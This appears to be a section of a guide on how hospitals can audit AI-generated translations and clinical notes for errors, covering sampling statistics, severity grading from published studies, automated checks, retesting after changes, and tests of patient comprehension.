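A hospital that releases some texts with little or no review can estimate how many errors it misses by auditing a sample. Each month it lists those texts and picks some with a random number generator. A qualified translator corrects each one in full against the source, without seeing its score, and a clinician grades the errors by severity. Counting complaints can't replace this audit, because patients usually don't know when a fluent instruction is wrong.

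The hospital needs a random sample if it wants to estimate an error rate. Lopez and colleagues recommend that translators grade a representative sample periodically, perhaps monthly, and label each error critical, major or minor. They suggest, as one option, having software pick texts that differ from one another as much as possible. This works well for finding unusual failures, but it over-represents unusual texts, so the error rate in the sample won't match the rate in the band. A hospital could add a few such texts to a random sample and count them separately.

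Finding no errors in an audit doesn't show that there are none in the band. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random texts contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no errors in 300 texts, the bound is about 1%, so a hospital that releases 10,000 such texts a year could be sending out up to 100 faulty ones. One error in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. For wrong doses, a hospital might want a bound of 0.1%, and the translator would then have to check 3,000 texts and find no such errors.

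The rule assumes that the translator notices every error. If they notice 80%, a clean audit of 300 texts is only as informative as a perfect audit of 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%. The hospital can measure the translator's catch rate by secretly adding texts with planted errors to the audit.

Audits, like calibration, are difficult for rare languages because there are too few texts. A hospital that produces five Somali texts a month needs five years to collect 300. If it checks all 60 from the first year and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 5%.

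Auditing several languages in one sample can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose 15 texts in a sample of 300 are Somali and the true Somali error rate is 10%. The audit has about a one in five chance of finding no Somali errors, and if the Spanish texts are clean too, the hospital may conclude that the whole band is safe, so each language needs its own count. To help hospitals pool their texts, Lopez and colleagues propose a shared collection of de-identified documents with checked translations, including documents in languages with little digital text.

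### Grading errors in AI-written notes

The most detailed severity scheme comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 wrote visit notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

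The researchers then placed each major error in one of five classes of harm (minor, significant, considerable, major or catastrophic), based on how badly it could hurt someone and how many people it could hurt. An error that could kill one patient is major, and one that could kill several is catastrophic. The number of patients matters for reusable text because a wrong phone number in a reminder template reaches everyone who gets the reminder until somebody notices, while the same mistake in a single reminder inconveniences one person.

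Across 18 experiments and 450 notes, the doctors found 191 sentences that the transcript didn't support, or 1.47% of all sentences in the notes, and judged 84 of them to be major. The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, 286 of them major. For every 100 notes, there were about 19 major unsupported sentences and 64 major omissions, which the low per-sentence percentages can obscure. The experiments included some poor prompts, so these averages don't describe the best version of the software. That version had no major omissions in 25 notes, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 12% of notes. The researchers had also refined their prompts on the same transcripts.

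*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a quicker approach at UC Davis Health. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used software that listened to visits and drafted 7,545 notes. The health system asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts for four kinds of problem: real information that the software had wrongly included or attributed, omissions, invented information and bias. Physicians graded each problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, excluding time spent reading the note.

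Physicians rated 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5% and information that shouldn't have been included in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error that scored 4 or 5. One draft added an instruction the physician hadn't planned, to start aspirin for ankle pain. Another wrongly told the patient to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

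The physicians had been in the room, so they could spot an omission that a reader of the note alone would miss. But the drafts were not a random sample, because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer than the 20 requested. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate of serious errors could be from about 3% to 8%. The audit also covered drafts before correction, so it doesn't show how many errors stayed in the medical record.

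The health system also combined the grades into a quality score out of 4, in which each kind of problem could subtract up to one point. A draft with one error of severity 5, an imminent danger, scores 3.0, while a draft with three different kinds of moderate problem, each of severity 2, scores worse at 2.8. A hospital should count its most serious errors separately because a combined score can hide them.

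In the vendor's editing data, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The researchers suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes, because a change could mean that physicians are becoming less vigilant. That seems reasonable as an early warning, but it is a weak measure of safety. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so an unedited note may have been correct.

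### Fixed checks

Some dangerous errors follow simple patterns, and software can look for them without a confidence score. It can compare the numbers, units and drug names in the source with those in the translation. It can also flag a sentence that is negated in only one language, or a "left" that has become "right". Asgari and colleagues' results support checking negations in particular. Negations made up about 30% of the unsupported statements in the notes, mostly appeared in the treatment plan, and contradicted what was said in the consultation.

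These checks can flag correct translations and miss errors. Spanish writers often write 2.5 as 2,5, and a translator may correctly turn "twice a day" into "every 12 hours". Spanish also uses double negatives, so counting negations would flag many correct sentences. A check that compares only digits would miss the English word "once" left untranslated in a Spanish instruction, where it means "eleven". Someone who knows Somali has to write and test the Somali word lists.

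A hospital should also check that the translation exists, is complete and is in the right language. In *Multi-Method Validation*, two of 704 translations failed because a content filter blocked them, probably over words for body parts or diseases. Such failures may be more common in leaflets on sexual health. A person should review any text that fails a check. A text that passes every check may still have errors the software didn't look for, so passing shouldn't reduce the amount of review it gets.

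### Testing again after a change

Like cut-offs, audit results go out of date. The count of clean texts for the rule of three goes back to zero after a change of model, prompt, language, document type or scoring software. A serious error, or a sudden shift in scores or in the amount of editing, should also trigger a new test.

A small change in procedure can greatly increase errors, even if it sounds safer. When Asgari and colleagues had the model list facts from the transcript before writing the note, major unsupported statements rose from 4 to 25 across 25 notes, compared with a structured prompt, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Lopez and colleagues suggest a similar extra step for translation, in which the model tidies up a messy English note before translating it. This may well help, but a hospital should test it before using it.

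Lopez and colleagues recommend testing on old documents after any change to the model, so that errors can't reach patients. They would follow this with a small trial limited to one language, one document type or a few translators, for perhaps two weeks. At ten texts a day, two weeks yields 140 texts, so even a trial that finds no errors only puts an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate. Such a trial can catch a badly broken update, but it can't justify leaving texts unread. Lopez and colleagues also propose recording the model used, the first draft, the final version and the editing time for each translation. A hospital that discovers a faulty update can then find every patient who received a text from it.

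Lopez and colleagues also propose that the software occasionally prompt translators to justify leaving a sentence unchanged, much as health record systems prompt clinicians about a possible drug interaction. This is aimed directly at overreliance on the draft, and it adds little work if the prompts are rare. They don't report testing it, though, and translators could learn to click through the prompts. A hospital could check whether this happens by including prompts for sentences with planted errors.

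### Testing what patients understand

A translation can be accurate and still fail if the patient can't follow it. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a February 2026 paper in which Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford propose judging AI translation by patients' comprehension and safety. Patients would have to understand a tool's translations about as well as those by certified human translators. This is a test of non-inferiority, in which researchers choose in advance the largest drop in comprehension they would accept, then collect enough data to rule out a bigger one.

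The number of readers needed depends on how large a drop in understanding the researchers would accept. If 90% of readers understand either version and the researchers want to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points, they need about 565 readers in each group under the usual statistical conventions. To rule out a drop of more than ten points, they need about 140 in each group. A large hospital could feasibly find that many Spanish speakers, but not that many Khmu speakers.

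Anyaegbuna and colleagues propose that hospitals rely on existing evidence for well-studied combinations, such as GPT-4o and Spanish, and spend their effort on monitoring. New uses, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text would need prospective studies by independent organisations before any hospital used the tool. A public registry modelled on ClinicalTrials.gov would list all the studies, so that developers couldn't publish only the favourable ones and small hospitals could use the results. The proposal sorts translation tools by risk and language, as the combined design does with single texts, but it doesn't use a model's confidence.

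FindATrial lists one study of this type, *Using AI to translate health guidance into multiple languages*. Adults in Canada with one of seven first languages read guidance on preventing long-term effects of COVID-19, translated by either ChatGPT or professional translators, then answer questions about what they understood. The guidance is general health information, so the results may not apply to instructions for one patient's medicines.

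Lopez and colleagues describe a version that a single hospital could run. A clinician picks five key points from an English discharge summary and turns them into open-ended questions. A patient representative answers them after reading only the translation, and the hospital grades the answers against the English original. This is better than asking patients whether they understood. The review of communication with migrants describes a pervasive "yes" culture, in which a patient seemed to follow the doctor and later admitted doubts to a nurse.

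The answers have to come from the English source, because a reader who understood a wrong dose in the translation would pass a test based on that translation. Five questions also leave most of a long document untested, so this check can't replace a translator who compares every sentence.
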